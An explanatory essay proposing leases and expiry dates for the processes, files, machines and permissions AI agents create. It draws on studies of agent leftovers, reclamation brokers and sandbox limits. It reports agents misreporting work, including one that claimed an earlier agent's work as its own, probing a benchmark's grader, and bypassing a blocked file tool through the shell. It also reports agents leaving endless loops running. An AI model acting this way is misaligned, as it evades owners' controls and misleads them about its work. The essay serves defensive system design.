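# Expiry by default for the things AI agents create

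## The idea of giving everything an agent creates an expiry date

Expiry by default is a design rule for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Everything an agent creates or receives during a task, such as a running program, a file, a rented machine or a permission, gets an expiry date. The system removes it on that date unless someone has decided to keep it. The idea comes from distributed systems, the field of computing in which many machines work together over a network. Engineers in that field have long had to deal with machines that reserve a resource and then crash before releasing it.

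### What an agent leaves behind

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI agent" for a system that runs on a language model and can plan and act towards a goal over many rounds. Unlike a chatbot, an agent acts through a command line, a file system, a browser and often accounts with outside services. An agent asked why a web shop is slow will log in and look for the cause, while a chatbot will list some likely ones.

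Suppose the owner of a web shop asks an agent that question. The agent rents three cloud machines at $2 an hour each to test the shop under heavy traffic. It adds a scheduled job that measures the shop's response time every hour, and it copies the customer database so it can try queries without touching the live one. It gets an access token, a string of characters that lets a program into a service without a password, and it writes 40 temporary files of measurements. It emails a supplier to ask about a product feed. It deletes an old log to free disk space. Then it finds the cause and fixes the problem by changing one line of the shop's configuration. The agent writes up its findings and the session ends.

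The agent's *footprint* is everything that is different because it acted, apart from the result the owner asked for. Much of this footprint is still running. The three machines together cost $6 an hour whether or not anyone uses them, which is $144 a day, or about $4,300 a month. The hourly job still times the shop, though nobody is investigating it any more. The database copy costs almost nothing but is probably the worst of these, because it gives a thief a second place to find the customers' details. Each of these is a *leftover*, meaning a process, file, machine, schedule or permission that still exists after its purpose has ended.

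Shapira and colleagues observed real agents leaving processes running on a small scale. They gave a handful of agents their own virtual machines for two weeks and had twenty researchers try to provoke them. One researcher told an agent named Ash to write a timestamp into a file and then watch the file for staleness. Ash started two background scripts that looped with no stopping condition, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly identified the problems, including that the processes would be hard to kill later, but left the existing two running. In another trial, two agents told to answer each other's messages kept replying for at least nine days, and one of them set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

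The researchers were trying to cause loops, so these cases don't show how often loops happen. On one simpler request, to keep checking some files, Ash stopped cleanly after a few minutes. But the requests were small and harmless, and none of them asked for anything permanent.

### Why leftovers stay

An operating system takes back a program's memory when the program ends, but most other things, such as files, scheduled jobs and rented machines, exist by default until someone deletes them. That works fairly well while the person who made them is still around. Someone who rented a machine sees the bill, or a colleague asks whose machine it is.

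An agent's session ends with its task, and an agent in a later session won't know what was set up unless the earlier one left a record. The shop's owner has read a report about a configuration line, so there may now be nobody, human or machine, who knows about the database copy. Someone who finds it six months later risks nothing by leaving it alone, but would be blamed if deleting it broke something.

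Having the agent clean up before it finishes helps, but an agent that crashes or runs out of budget halfway never reaches the cleanup, and its list of what it started can be wrong. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how three coding agents control their background tasks: Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex CLI (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google). In all five runs with Claude Code, the tool for stopping a task reported success and removed the task from the agent's list, but the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped the right process every time, so developers can fix this fault. Until they do, an agent that works from its list at the end of a job will miss processes that are still running.

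### What a lease is

With a lease, things expire by default instead of lasting until someone removes them. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract giving its holder "specified rights over property for a limited period of time" and uses it to keep cached copies of files consistent on a network where any machine might fail. Leases are attractive for agents because they end even if the agent is no longer running or hasn't kept an accurate list of what it created.

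The *grantor* is the system that gives out a lease, and the *holder* is the agent or program that receives it. The *term* is the length of the lease, and *renewal* extends the lease before it ends. If the lease isn't renewed, the grantor carries out *reclamation* by stopping the process, deleting the file or handing back the machine. Making something permanent requires a *decision to keep*, an explicit act that removes the lease, by someone entitled to make that decision.

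Expiry has milder consequences for Gray and Cheriton's own leases. The file stays on the server, and the holder has to check with the server before using its copy again. For agents, the word "lease" has to cover two arrangements. A *resource lease* covers a thing, which is removed when the lease expires. A *permission lease* covers a right to act, such as the right the access token carries. When it expires, the right ends, but anything the agent has already done with it is not undone.

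In the web shop, a four-hour lease on the three machines would limit the cost of forgetting them to $24 after the last renewal. Leases remove the old default's need for someone to find and delete leftovers, and instead require anyone who still wants a thing to renew it. That seems the better default with agents, because people who want a thing usually know that they want it, whereas the owner who would gain from deleting the database copy may not know that it exists. However, a machine that everybody relies on will still be deleted when its lease expires if nobody renews it.

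Leases also depend on what security engineers call *complete mediation*, which here means that the agent can create or use things only through the system that grants the leases. Current agents do not meet this condition by default. Li and colleagues had Gemini CLI write a file outside its permitted folder, which the agent's file tool does not allow. In all five runs the model wrote the file with a shell command, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the attempt. A lease system built only into the file tool would have no record of that file and could not reclaim it.

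### Sorting the web shop

The agent did eight things, and they call for three kinds of treatment.

| What the agent did | What should happen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rented three machines | Vanish | Only the traffic test used them |
| Added an hourly job | Vanish | The investigation is over |
| Copied the customer database | Vanish | The original is enough, and the copy is a risk |
| Obtained an access token | Vanish | The agent has no further use for the access |
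| Wrote 40 temporary files | Vanish | The findings are in the report |
| Changed one configuration line | Stay | It is the cure |
| Emailed a supplier | Cannot be taken back | The message is in someone else's inbox |
| Deleted an old log | Cannot be taken back | Nothing remains to put on a lease |

The configuration line is harder to classify. Taken literally, the owner's request was only a question, and the change goes beyond it. But few people ask why their shop is slow out of curiosity, so the line counts here as part of the result and not as footprint. A grantor can't tell this from the line itself, which looks like any other change the agent made. If the line expired along with the temporary files, the old setting would come back and the shop would slow down again, perhaps a week later, with nobody connecting the two events. Somebody therefore has to decide to keep it.

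An expiry date can't undo the sending of the email or the deletion of the log. The email has reached a machine that the shop's owner does not control, and the agent's deletion of the log left nothing to expire. A backup might restore the log, but that wouldn't involve a lease.

Even the things that should vanish may leave effects behind. If the agent had pasted a few customer records into its email, deleting the database copy would not retrieve them. Reclaiming the token prevents further use but does not undo anything already done with it. The rent for the hours before the lease ended has also already been spent.

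### The rival approach

An older proposal tries to limit side effects by changing the agent's objective. An *impact penalty*, or impact regularization, lowers the agent's reward or the score of its plan in proportion to how much the agent changes the world relative to a *baseline*, such as the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. With a well-chosen penalty, the web-shop agent might have found the slow setting without renting any machines, whereas with a lease it still rents them but loses them later.

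### Who proposed limited lifetimes for agents

Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain made the case for this idea in "We Need to Control AI Agents Now", published in The Atlantic in July 2024. He returned to the argument that October in a podcast episode, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024). Zittrain describes agents by three traits, each a matter of degree. They work out their own steps from a general goal, act on the world outside their sandbox, and keep running unattended, which he calls "set-it-and-forget-it".

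The last of these is the reason for a time limit. Somebody could pay in advance for ten years of computing, start a program and leave it running, and by the time it did harm, "whoever got it started might be long gone". Zittrain contrasts this with services that a customer has to keep paying for, where each payment is a natural checkpoint and the subscription can be traced back to a person.

Zittrain took his remedy from the way the internet handles lost packets. Each packet carries a time-to-live, a counter that every router lowers by one, and the router that lowers it to zero discards the packet. Without this limit, a routing mistake could keep packets circulating forever. (Zittrain speaks loosely of 256 hops, but the usual field is eight bits wide, so the count can start no higher than 255.) An agent would similarly halt after a set number of steps until a person revived it. Some kinds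 of agent might get more steps than others. Outsiders could also see the allowance on an agent's label, and might question why an agent had been given a million steps.

Zittrain's time-to-live proposal limits how many steps an agent can take but doesn't limit how long the things it creates last. An expired network packet leaves nothing behind, but an agent that halts at its thousandth step can leave machines running. The web-shop agent could plausibly finish in a few dozen steps, in which case it would never reach the cap. Zittrain's remark about subscriptions is closer to a lease than his time-to-live is, since somebody has to keep renewing a service that lapses when payments stop.

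By 2026 others were putting time limits on the things an agent holds, but each covered only some of them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives every permission a time-to-live, and the system removes the permission when that time is up. Li and colleagues want the web content that agents fetch to have an owner, a size limit and an expiry. It currently has none of these, and in their tests it was still in the session's transcript after the task in all 15 runs.

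Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, come closer to the general rule. They would let a user require that an agent's access, integrations and scheduled jobs all be removed when its task ends, after which the user would have to invoke or install the agent again. The user has to ask for this, but they do make deletion the default for data the agent collects, once the task no longer needs it. They consider it worthwhile to ask whether a similar principle should apply to the agent's continued presence, but leave that question for other work.

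Anthropic's Claude Code already uses a narrow version of this idea. A recurring job that belongs to a session fires one last time seven days after its creation and then deletes itself. According to the documentation, the reason is that the limit "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". The job can't be renewed in the strict sense. A user who wants it to run longer must cancel and recreate it before the seven days are up, or move it to one of the product's durable schedulers. The limit applies only to the schedule, so if the job rented a machine on its second day, the machine would still exist and still be billed after the job was deleted.

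## Finding out what an agent leaves behind

Before putting an agent's creations on leases, an owner needs to know what the agent creates and how much of it remains. With complete mediation, the grantor would already have a record of this. Current agents can bypass the grantor through the shell, so the owner has to inspect the machines and accounts directly. The basic method is to take inventories before the task, when the agent finishes and some time later, and then compare them.

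### Three inventories

Each inventory should cover processes, files, schedules, cloud resources and permissions. The operating system can list running processes, and scheduled jobs are stored in a few known places, such as the tables of cron, the standard Linux scheduler. Files should be recorded by name and by hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, because the hash changes if an agent overwrites the file under the same name. The cloud provider can list rented machines and storage, though often for only one region at a time. Permissions are the hardest to collect because, although login keys are on the machine, only the service that issued an access token has a record of whether it still works.

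Call the inventories *B* (before), *A* (after) and *L* (later). Whatever is in *A* but not in *B* appeared during the task, and the part of it that is also in *L* has outlived the task. Whatever is in *B* but not in *A* has disappeared. Anything in *L* that is in neither *A* nor *B* appeared after the agent stopped, perhaps because something it left running created it. For the web shop, with a week between the last two inventories, the comparison might look like this:

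| | Before | When the agent finishes | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented machines | 0 | 3 | 3, and another $1,008 of rent |
| Hourly timing job | None | 1 | 1, after 168 more runs |
| Copies of the customer database | 0 | 1 | 1, now a week out of date |
| Agent's access tokens | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Temporary files | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Configuration line | Old value | New value | New value |
| Old log | Present | Missing | Missing |

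The third inventory is useful because the second, taken when the agent finishes, can include processes that are still shutting down and will be gone in a few seconds. The second can also miss a job scheduled for next Monday, which does nothing visible until then.

The owner still can't tell from the table what to delete. Both the configuration line and the database copy appear only as differences, so someone who knows what each was for has to decide which is a leftover. The email to the supplier isn't in the table because it left nothing on the shop's machines to delete.

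### Working out what the agent made

The comparison would also include changes the agent didn't make, such as a machine a colleague might have rented during the web-shop task, or the files the operating system writes all day. Researchers avoid this problem by starting every run in a fresh container, an isolated environment where nothing else is running. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li et al.) does this for its coding-agent tests. A live shop can't, but its owner can give the agent its own user account and cloud credentials, so that most of what it creates is recorded under the agent's name.

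If several agents share an account, the next clue is each process's parent, the process that started it. The chain of parents normally leads back to the agent. But when a parent exits before its child, Linux usually makes init, the first process on the machine, the child's new parent, which breaks the chain.

*MemMux* (2026) describes a tool for running many coding agents in parallel that samples each task's family of processes while the task runs. If a process it has sampled later appears outside every family, the tool flags it as escaped. But it never flags a process that detaches before the first sample, however long that process survives. A before-and-after comparison would find such a process running at the second inventory, but would not show which task started it. An owner with several agents therefore needs both methods.

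The agent's own log isn't safe to rely on, because in Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Code and Codex CLI could both rewrite their own transcripts when running without permission checks. Claude Code also has checkpoints, which let a user rewind the code and the conversation, but they don't undo changes made through shell commands, so rewinding doesn't bring back the state recorded in the first inventory.

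Even a careful inventory can mislead. Li and colleagues list the mistakes that gave them false results, and several apply here. One tool printed "deleted" for a command that the agent's software had refused to run, so they judged results by the state of the container rather than the tool's output. In another test, two agents used a fetch tool that refuses internal addresses, so no page arrived and the search for leftover page content passed without testing anything. They also couldn't identify the right process by picking the newest one, because the agent's own commands were newer, so they had to look for a marker in the process's command line.

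Sampling can also miss processes, and theirs missed one of fifteen short-lived helper processes. This matters less when looking for leftovers, because a process that has ended is not itself left behind. But it could have written a file or started something else before it ended.

### Background processes that survive a stop

The failed stops that Li and colleagues found in Claude Code have a fairly simple cause. An agent usually starts a background command through a shell, which makes two processes, and the task's identifier refers to the shell. When the agent stops the task, only the shell ends, and the command passes to init and keeps running.

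Gemini CLI's identifiers also refer to the shell. Gemini CLI can list background processes but has no tool for stopping them. Codex CLI sends Ctrl-C to the terminal session where the command is running. The appendix to *Ring-0 by Default* also reports that Claude Code and Gemini CLI leave behind background processes whose parent has exited, while Codex CLI collects at least some of its own.

In these runs a script replaced the model and issued the tool calls, so the faults are in the software around the model and a better model would not remove them. A better model could look in the process table and kill the command directly, but only if it doubted a report that the stop had succeeded. Each product had only five runs. Li and colleagues note that five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%, though scripted runs should vary little. They have told the vendors about the faults,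 so newer versions may behave differently.

There is a well-known way to stop an ordinary child process and the processes it started. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose stop tool sends a termination request to the whole process group, meaning the command and its child processes. The tool waits five seconds, then kills the command if it is still running. Signalling the group also ends processes such as the file watchers that a development web server starts. A process that has moved itself to a new group would keep running, so the agent still ought to check afterwards.

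*MemMux* tested three ways of shutting down up to ten agents, each with one child process holding memory. Ten seconds after a shutdown that killed only the agents, every child was still running. These leftover processes held 30.6 MiB of memory with one agent and 303 MiB with ten. The paper's new tool left nothing behind, but neither did tmux, a long-established terminal session manager. Owners who start their agents carefully can apparently avoid this kind of leftover without new software.

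Any lease system would also need to use the command's own identifier. If the grantor used the shell's identifier to reclaim the process, it would record a successful reclamation while the command kept running.

### Loops with no end condition

In those tests the software failed to stop something, whereas Shapira and colleagues observed agents starting things that had no stopping point. A researcher designed the request behind Ash's two endless scripts to cause trouble, since each check would change the file that Ash was checking. Ash avoided a loop in its own conversation by handing the work to the scripts, which looped instead.

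The person who made the request was not Ash's owner, so the owner would have had no reason to look for two scripts on the server. Shapira and colleagues write that these short conversational requests caused permanent changes to the owner's infrastructure.

The test of two agents relaying messages to each other is weaker evidence than it first appeared. According to one published account, the relay ran for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. According to the version on the project's website, which links to the message logs, it ran for about an hour on February 8, 2026, after which the agents ended their own relay jobs. The shorter figure seems more reliable. During that hour, the agents designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for. It isn't clear whether the jobs they ended included the open-ended one that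 the second agent, Flux, had set up to check for messages.

The relay test followed a real incident that shows how hard it can be to work out the cause of a loop while it is happening. Two agents seemed to be stuck answering each other, and the owner panicked and took Flux down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages to write more.

Scheduled jobs in this study often failed to run until a software upgrade on February 10. A list of running processes would have missed a job that existed but had never run, and the upgrade could have started it, so it is worth inspecting the schedules themselves. But Shapira and colleagues found that their agents, which used two models from early 2026 and had an unrestricted shell, rarely created scheduled jobs unless the owner directed them to.

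### How often agents clean up after a repair

The best evidence on rates comes from Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), whose *InfraBench* is a set of tests in which agents repair or deploy computer systems. They tested 18 configurations, each a coding agent paired with a particular model, on 12 tasks, with three attempts scheduled per task (648 in total). The tasks included restoring power to a server, recovering a database and setting up a distributed storage system.

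Each attempt began on a freshly prepared system. The agent had full administrator rights and typically 30 minutes, after which the researchers froze the system and ran checks that the agent hadn't seen. They then sorted the checks into three groups.

| Checks | What they test | Passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | The system works again | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% |
| Durability | The repair survives a restart or a reapplied configuration | 131 of 162 | 80.9% |
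| Cleanup | No open incident records, deployment residue or stale settings remain | 189 of 486 | 38.9% |

The drop is large, but the three rates come from different mixtures of tasks. All the cleanup checks come from two tasks, both of which Gao and colleagues classed as hard. Agents passed 188 of 432 checks (44%) on the task involving Slurm, a program that schedules jobs on computing clusters, and 1 of 54 on the task involving Pelican, a platform for sharing scientific data. The Slurm task supplies almost nine tenths of the cleanup checks, so the overall rate of 38.9% mostly reflects that one task. Gao and colleagues say that this figure identifies a weakness in this set of tasks and is not a general rate of cleanup failure.

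The Pelican task reproduces a real incident at a university computing center. Staff had rebuilt a server, and its new identity didn't match the one in the central registry, which blocked users from their data. A full repair had to restore trust between the machines, get the dependent services running and close the incident. In 53 of the 54 times this last step was checked, the marker for an open incident was still there at the end. Many of these repairs were otherwise good, and strong attempts passed 14 of the task's 15 checks.

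Those strong attempts still scored only about half marks, because the scoring gives more weight to checks that few attempts pass. The one attempt that closed the incident used Grok 4.5, and the same configuration failed to close it in its other two. The paper doesn't include the task instructions, so readers can't tell whether the agents knew there was a marker to remove. If they didn't, the 1-in-54 rate partly measures how often an agent looks for obligations nobody has mentioned. That is still useful to know, since users rarely list everything that needs clearing up.

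The cleanup rate includes things the agents did not create, so it does not measure what share of their own creations they delete. The incident marker and some of the outdated Slurm settings were part of the situation the agents had to repair, and a lease on whatever the agent created would have left them in place. An incident marker also should not simply expire, because operators would then see a closed incident that nobody had checked.

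Gao and colleagues looked at the records of what the agents had done and found that they tended to stop at a visible sign of success, without checking what else remained. All 18 configurations missed some cleanup in at least one attempt, including the strongest, Claude Code with the model Fable 5, which had a mean score of 89.2% and completed 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly. In the same way, an agent that stops once the web shop is fast again would leave its three machines running.

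A log of the agent's commands would not have revealed the problem, because failing to close an incident isn't a command. Only an inspection of the final state can find it. Gao and colleagues had a language model review 16,511 recorded commands for dangerous actions, and it raised 27 flags. Of these, 22 were for agents probing the test's grading system. That casts some doubt on the scores, though 19 of the 22 occurred on a database task that has no cleanup checks.

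None of the 12 tasks used managed cloud services, so *InfraBench* doesn't yet measure the kind of leftover that costs the web shop most. Gao and colleagues plan to add such tasks.

### What leftovers do to the next agent

Because every *InfraBench* attempt starts on a fresh system, one agent's leftovers never reach the next. In ordinary work they do. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, tested what happens when an agent starts from the state in which another agent left a task. (They are a different group from the one behind *Ring-0 by Default*.)

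They first had agents based on three fairly cheap models attempt tasks from two existing benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench. In DeepSWE, an agent changes a code repository, and in Terminal-Bench it can change a whole machine. They kept only attempts that the agent submitted as complete but that still failed hidden tests. Two people checked that each one was a coherent attempt at the task. This produced 198 starting states from 111 tasks. Some of the Terminal-Bench states included installed software and running virtual machines.

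Five other agents then received the original request and one of these states, without being told that anyone had tried before. Every agent did worse than when it started the same tasks from scratch. Success rates fell by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on DeepSWE and by 20.6 to 34.9 on Terminal-Bench. Gemini-3.8-Flash, for example, fell from 72.2% to 20.0% on DeepSWE. Much of the work in these states was already done, since the median DeepSWE state passed 98.4% of the hidden tests.

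On DeepSWE, every second agent inspected the earlier changes, and none discarded them and started again. In failed runs, they kept between 86.4% and 98.6% of the lines the first agent had written. Depending on the agent, between 58.9% and 88.2% of failed runs ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the start. Li, Liu and colleagues call this "acceptance bias", meaning that the agent judges what is left to do from the inherited work without checking this against the request.

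In one case, the state left by an earlier agent failed 11 tests, all of which Gemini-3.8-Flash could pass from a clean start. Given that state, the model inspected the earlier changes, ran the package's own tests, which passed, and submitted without changing any files. Its final message described the earlier agent's work as its own.

Recognizing the problem helped only somewhat. In 11 of 30 sampled failed runs, GPT-6-Sol named the fault in the inherited work and tried to repair it, but its success rate on DeepSWE still fell by 32 points. Three of the other agents succeeded less often, by 14.0 to 22.7 points, in runs where they kept more of the old work than they usually did. This could be partly because agents keep more on harder tasks, so it doesn't prove that keeping the work caused the failures.

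These results concern unfinished work on the same task, and the researchers selected states they knew were faulty. A forgotten timing job in the web shop might not affect an agent changing the shop's logo. The risk is greater if the owner complains again that the shop is slow, because the next agent could mistake the old database copy or the abandoned test machines for part of the proper setup. Inspecting them might not prevent the mistake.

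Expiry would not have removed the faulty code in this experiment, because the first agent had handed it over as the finished result. A record of leases could at least show the next agent which task a file or machine came from and when, information the agents in *SWE-Residual* did not have. This might not help, though. Li, Liu and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, Recovery-Bench, which found that giving an agent more context from a failed attempt can make it do worse.

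## Granting machines, files and processes on a lease

Under a lease system, an agent must request each thing it wants to create, and the grantor provides it for a set term. The agent can renew the lease before the term ends or let it lapse.

### Leases on cached files

Gray and Cheriton's 1989 protocol was for workstations that keep local copies of files from a central server. A local copy saves a trip over the network, but it goes out of date when somebody changes the original. When a workstation holds a lease on a file, the server doesn't let anyone change the file without that workstation's approval until the lease expires.

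Their example is a workstation running latex, a typesetting program stored on the server. The first run fetches the program with a lease of ten seconds. A run five seconds later uses the local copy without contacting the server, but a run after the lease expires has to check with the server first. If an administrator installs a new version of latex while several workstations hold leases, the server asks each of them for approval, and each one that approves discards its copy. If one has crashed and doesn't answer, the server waits at most ten seconds for that lease to end before installing the new version.

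The server can crash too, and it must still honor the leases it granted before the crash. It only has to record the longest term it granted, not every lease, and hold back all changes for that long after restarting. Clock errors matter more, because a fast clock on the server could let a change through while a workstation is still using its old copy, though a slow one only causes extra messages.

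The time limit keeps one crashed workstation from holding up everyone else indefinitely. Without it, the server would have to either delay the new version of latex until that workstation recovered or install it and leave the workstation with the old one. The Andrew file system, an earlier design, took the second approach, and a workstation cut off from the server could use outdated files for up to ten minutes.

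Limiting an agent's footprint is a different problem because nobody is waiting to use the web shop's three test machines. The harm comes from their continuing to exist, so the end of a lease has to trigger their deletion. An agent that loses its lease too early could therefore lose its data, whereas a workstation would only send one extra message.

### From cached files to any resource

Jini, a system from the late 1990s for connecting Java programs over a network, extended leases to resources in general. Apache River's *Jini Distributed Leasing Specification* covers storage, access to objects, notifications and directory entries. It starts from partial failure, where one machine in a group crashes or loses its connection while the others keep running. If programs must release resources themselves, a program that crashes first leaves its resources occupied.

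In Jini, the holder asks for a duration and the grantor grants that or less. The same goes for renewals, which the grantor can also refuse. A refusal doesn't cut short the time already granted. A renewal replaces the remaining time instead of adding to it, so a holder that renews for an hour with ten minutes left has 60 minutes, not 70. A holder that finishes early can cancel. Expiry has the same effect as cancelling but needs no message from the holder, so a crashed program's resources are still freed.

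Jini's leases run for a duration rather than until a set time, because the clocks on two distant machines may be minutes apart but will measure an hour almost identically. The holder should count from when it sent its request. If it counted from when the answer arrived, a slow network could make it overestimate the time left.

Another reason the specification gives for leases, unrelated to crashes, is that long-lived systems fill up with things that somebody stored and forgot. Usually an administrator clears them out once space runs short, with no real evidence of what is still in use. Under a lease, keeping something requires "renewed proof of interest". Ordinary file systems and databases in effect grant infinite leases. Jini also lets a program request a lease that lasts forever if the program takes responsibility for freeing the resource. A grantor for agents should probably refuse such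 requests, since if an agent always made them, everything it created would again be kept by default.

### A broker for agents

In Jini, services grant leases themselves. Most cloud providers and file systems don't, so an agent needs a *broker* that creates things on its behalf and grants the leases on them. The broker holds the cloud account. When the agent asks for a machine, the broker rents it, records the lease and gives the agent a handle, a reference that works only through the broker. When the lease ends, the broker can remove the machine without the agent's help.

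The record should list the agent, the person it works for, the purpose, the end date, the parent task and the provider's identifier for the machine. The purpose is easy to leave out, but the web shop's owner would need it if they found an unexplained copy of the customer database.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LeaseGuard*, built a broker that keeps leases on processes, files, network sockets, locks and shared capacity to stop an agent from destroying something that another task is using. They tested it on 60 conflicts with two small models, of 0.6 and 2 billion parameters. When a prompt told the models to preserve other tasks' resources, they still destroyed them in 73.3% of runs. With the broker this fell to zero, and the share of runs in which both tasks succeeded rose from 21.7% to 91.7%. Because the models were so small and chose from a fixed list of actions, the 73.3% is weak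 evidence about current agents. The zero is more informative, because the broker enforces the rule whatever the model chooses.

Their work also shows two ways a lease record can go wrong. One file can have several names, so the broker has to resolve each name to a single identity before looking for a lease. The first version also accepted a task identifier in the request as proof of ownership, so a request with a forged identifier could destroy another task's resource. The second version also checks which user or account is behind the task.

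The most detailed design is by Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*. It splits the grant into six steps:

1. **Propose:** the agent asks for a machine, and the broker checks that the task allows it.
2. **Reserve:** the broker sets aside the money or other inputs.
3. **Dispatch:** the broker records the request, then sends it to the provider.
4. **Quarantine:** the machine arrives, but the agent can't use it yet.
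5. **Resolve:** the broker asks the provider what the machine can actually do.
6. **Activate:** if that is within the task's limits, the agent gets a handle.

Quarantine guards against a provider delivering more than the agent asked for. Zhu and Wang imagine a task that is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only machine. The price and the order are correct, so checks on the purchase alone would pass, but the machine comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. The danger for a lease system is that such a machine could rent more machines without the broker having any record of them.

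Recording each request before sending it prevents another kind of leftover. If the connection fails after the provider creates a machine but before the response arrives, an agent working without the broker might retry the request and leave the first machine running unnoticed. The broker attaches a key to each request so that it can look up the request with the provider after a failure. If the machine turns up late, it goes into quarantine. This works only with providers that support looking up requests by key.

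Each active resource is linked to the grant it came from and to any resource that helped create it. When a grant or resource expires, the broker *fences* it and everything that depended on it, which blocks any further use. Fencing a machine frees its place under the task's limits, because those limits cover what the agent can still use. The machine may still exist and cost money, so a lease system also has to delete it. A refund alone doesn't free a resource's place, because an agent refunded for a credential may still have it.

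Zhu and Wang prove that, under stated assumptions, the design keeps agents within their limits. Their reference version accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a test with Docker containers, both permitted requests completed and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorized start. Zhu and Wang wrote these cases themselves, so the tests are good evidence that the logic works but weak evidence of how the design would perform with real agents and cloud providers.

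### Tying processes to their task

A broker also has to track which processes belong to which task, and the chain of parent processes can break. Linux control groups avoid this problem because a new process starts in its parent's group and stays there when the parent exits, so the broker can still find it. *AgentCgroup* (2026) matches these groups to an agent's individual tool calls to control each call's use of machine resources, and a broker could use the same groups for reclamation. An agent with administrator rights could still move a process to another group.

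Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThunderAgent*, examined an existing setup in which sandboxes, the isolated environments where agents run commands, remained after their workflows finished. Disk use grew steadily until it exceeded the system's capacity. Their own system records which sandboxes each agent program uses and removes them when the program ends. It used up to 4.2 times less disk space than existing systems. However, it relies on a signal that the program has ended, whereas a lease would still work if that signal never came.

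### What the broker cannot see

Zhu and Wang's first listed assumption is complete mediation, and *LeaseGuard* also depends on it because commands from a privileged shell bypass its broker. If an agent finds a cloud key in a configuration file, it can rent a machine without going through the broker. That machine has no lease and will run until somebody finds it. The owner may be less likely to look for it because they trust the broker's list.

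The most direct fix is to remove the other paths. The broker keeps the real credentials, and the agent gets only handles. Some providers return a credential directly to the requester. Zhu and Wang would put a gateway in front of these providers and leave out any service where that isn't possible.

This is harder for files and processes, because an agent with a shell can create them in countless ways. Putting the agent in a sandbox and leasing the whole sandbox is more practical. Everything the agent makes inside disappears with the sandbox, including files the broker has no record of. A single lease can also replace many small ones, much as Gray and Cheriton proposed one lease per major directory for a system's shared programs.

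An owner can also take regular inventories of the agent's accounts and compare them with the broker's records. Anything new that has no lease was probably created without going through the broker. This finds leftovers but doesn't prevent them, and it works only for accounts the owner knows about.

### Leases on laboratory instruments

Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LAP*, propose leases for agents that run laboratory instruments. (The three Zhus in this section are different people.) An agent asks to reserve an instrument for a set period, under either an exclusive or a shared lease. An exclusive lease lets only one agent run experiments. A shared lease lets several agents read the instrument's state and data but change nothing. An instrument can't have both kinds of lease at once. An agent that is refused learns who holds the lease and when it ends, so it can wait or look elsewhere.

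In their worked example, an agent developing a solar-cell material takes two-hour exclusive leases on a synthesis robot and an X-ray instrument. If the agent crashes, it stops renewing the leases, and the instruments become free when they expire. If it only freezes, it may resume and send a command after another agent has taken over. Each grant therefore has a higher number than the last, and the instrument rejects commands with an old number. An emergency stop bypasses the lease, so that a reservation can't keep a dangerous instrument running.

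A lease can also have a cost cap. The instrument adds up the declared cost of every task run under the lease and refuses the next one if it would push the total over the cap. The cap is meant to stop an agent stuck in a loop of experiments that are each safe and affordable. A time limit alone wouldn't stop it, since the agent could keep renewing the lease.

LAP has a specification but no implementation yet. Apart from the cap, it has much the same purpose as the 1989 protocol, which is to stop a crashed holder from blocking others. When a lease lapses, the instrument and any samples the agent has made remain.

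### Sandboxes with a time limit

Services that run sandboxes for agents already put time limits on them, though not all do so by default. E2B, which rents sandboxes to developers, ends each one after five minutes unless the user chooses another limit, up to 24 hours on its Pro plan. A program can in effect renew a sandbox by resetting the clock while it is running. Vercel, a cloud company, also sets a default of five minutes, but the limit applies to a session, which is one run of the virtual machine. The sandbox itself has a name and outlasts the session.

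Cua's *Expire pools and claims automatically* describes an optional time limit that counts from the sandbox's creation. Reconnecting doesn't extend it. Cua recommends the limit as a backstop for interrupted jobs and tells users to check afterwards that the sandbox is gone. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many machines, an agent's sandbox can have a shutdown time. According to Kubernetes' *Runtime API*, a sandbox without one "never expires".

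| Service | Limit if the user sets none | What ends | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 5 minutes | The sandbox and its contents | Everything, if the user chose pausing over deletion |
| Vercel | 5 minutes | The session | The named sandbox and its saved state |
| Cua | None from this setting | The sandbox, if the user sets a limit | The sandbox, until deletion finishes |
| Kubernetes | None | The running container and its network service, if the user sets a time | The sandbox's own record, depending on a setting |

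When a sandbox's term ends, E2B can either delete it or pause it. Deleting it removes whatever the agent left inside. Pausing it stops the machine, but E2B keeps its full state indefinitely, so a database copy inside would survive.

A sandbox's time limit also applies only inside the sandbox. If a program in the sandbox rents a cloud machine or adds a scheduled job to another server, that machine or job will outlast the sandbox, so it needs its own lease.

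### Agents built to last for months

Some platforms instead keep agents by default. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, a guide for developers, describes agents that exist for weeks or months but are active only occasionally. Its example is a project-management agent that checks deadlines every morning and answers email. The agent hibernates between events, with its stored data and schedules intact, until a message or an alarm wakes it.

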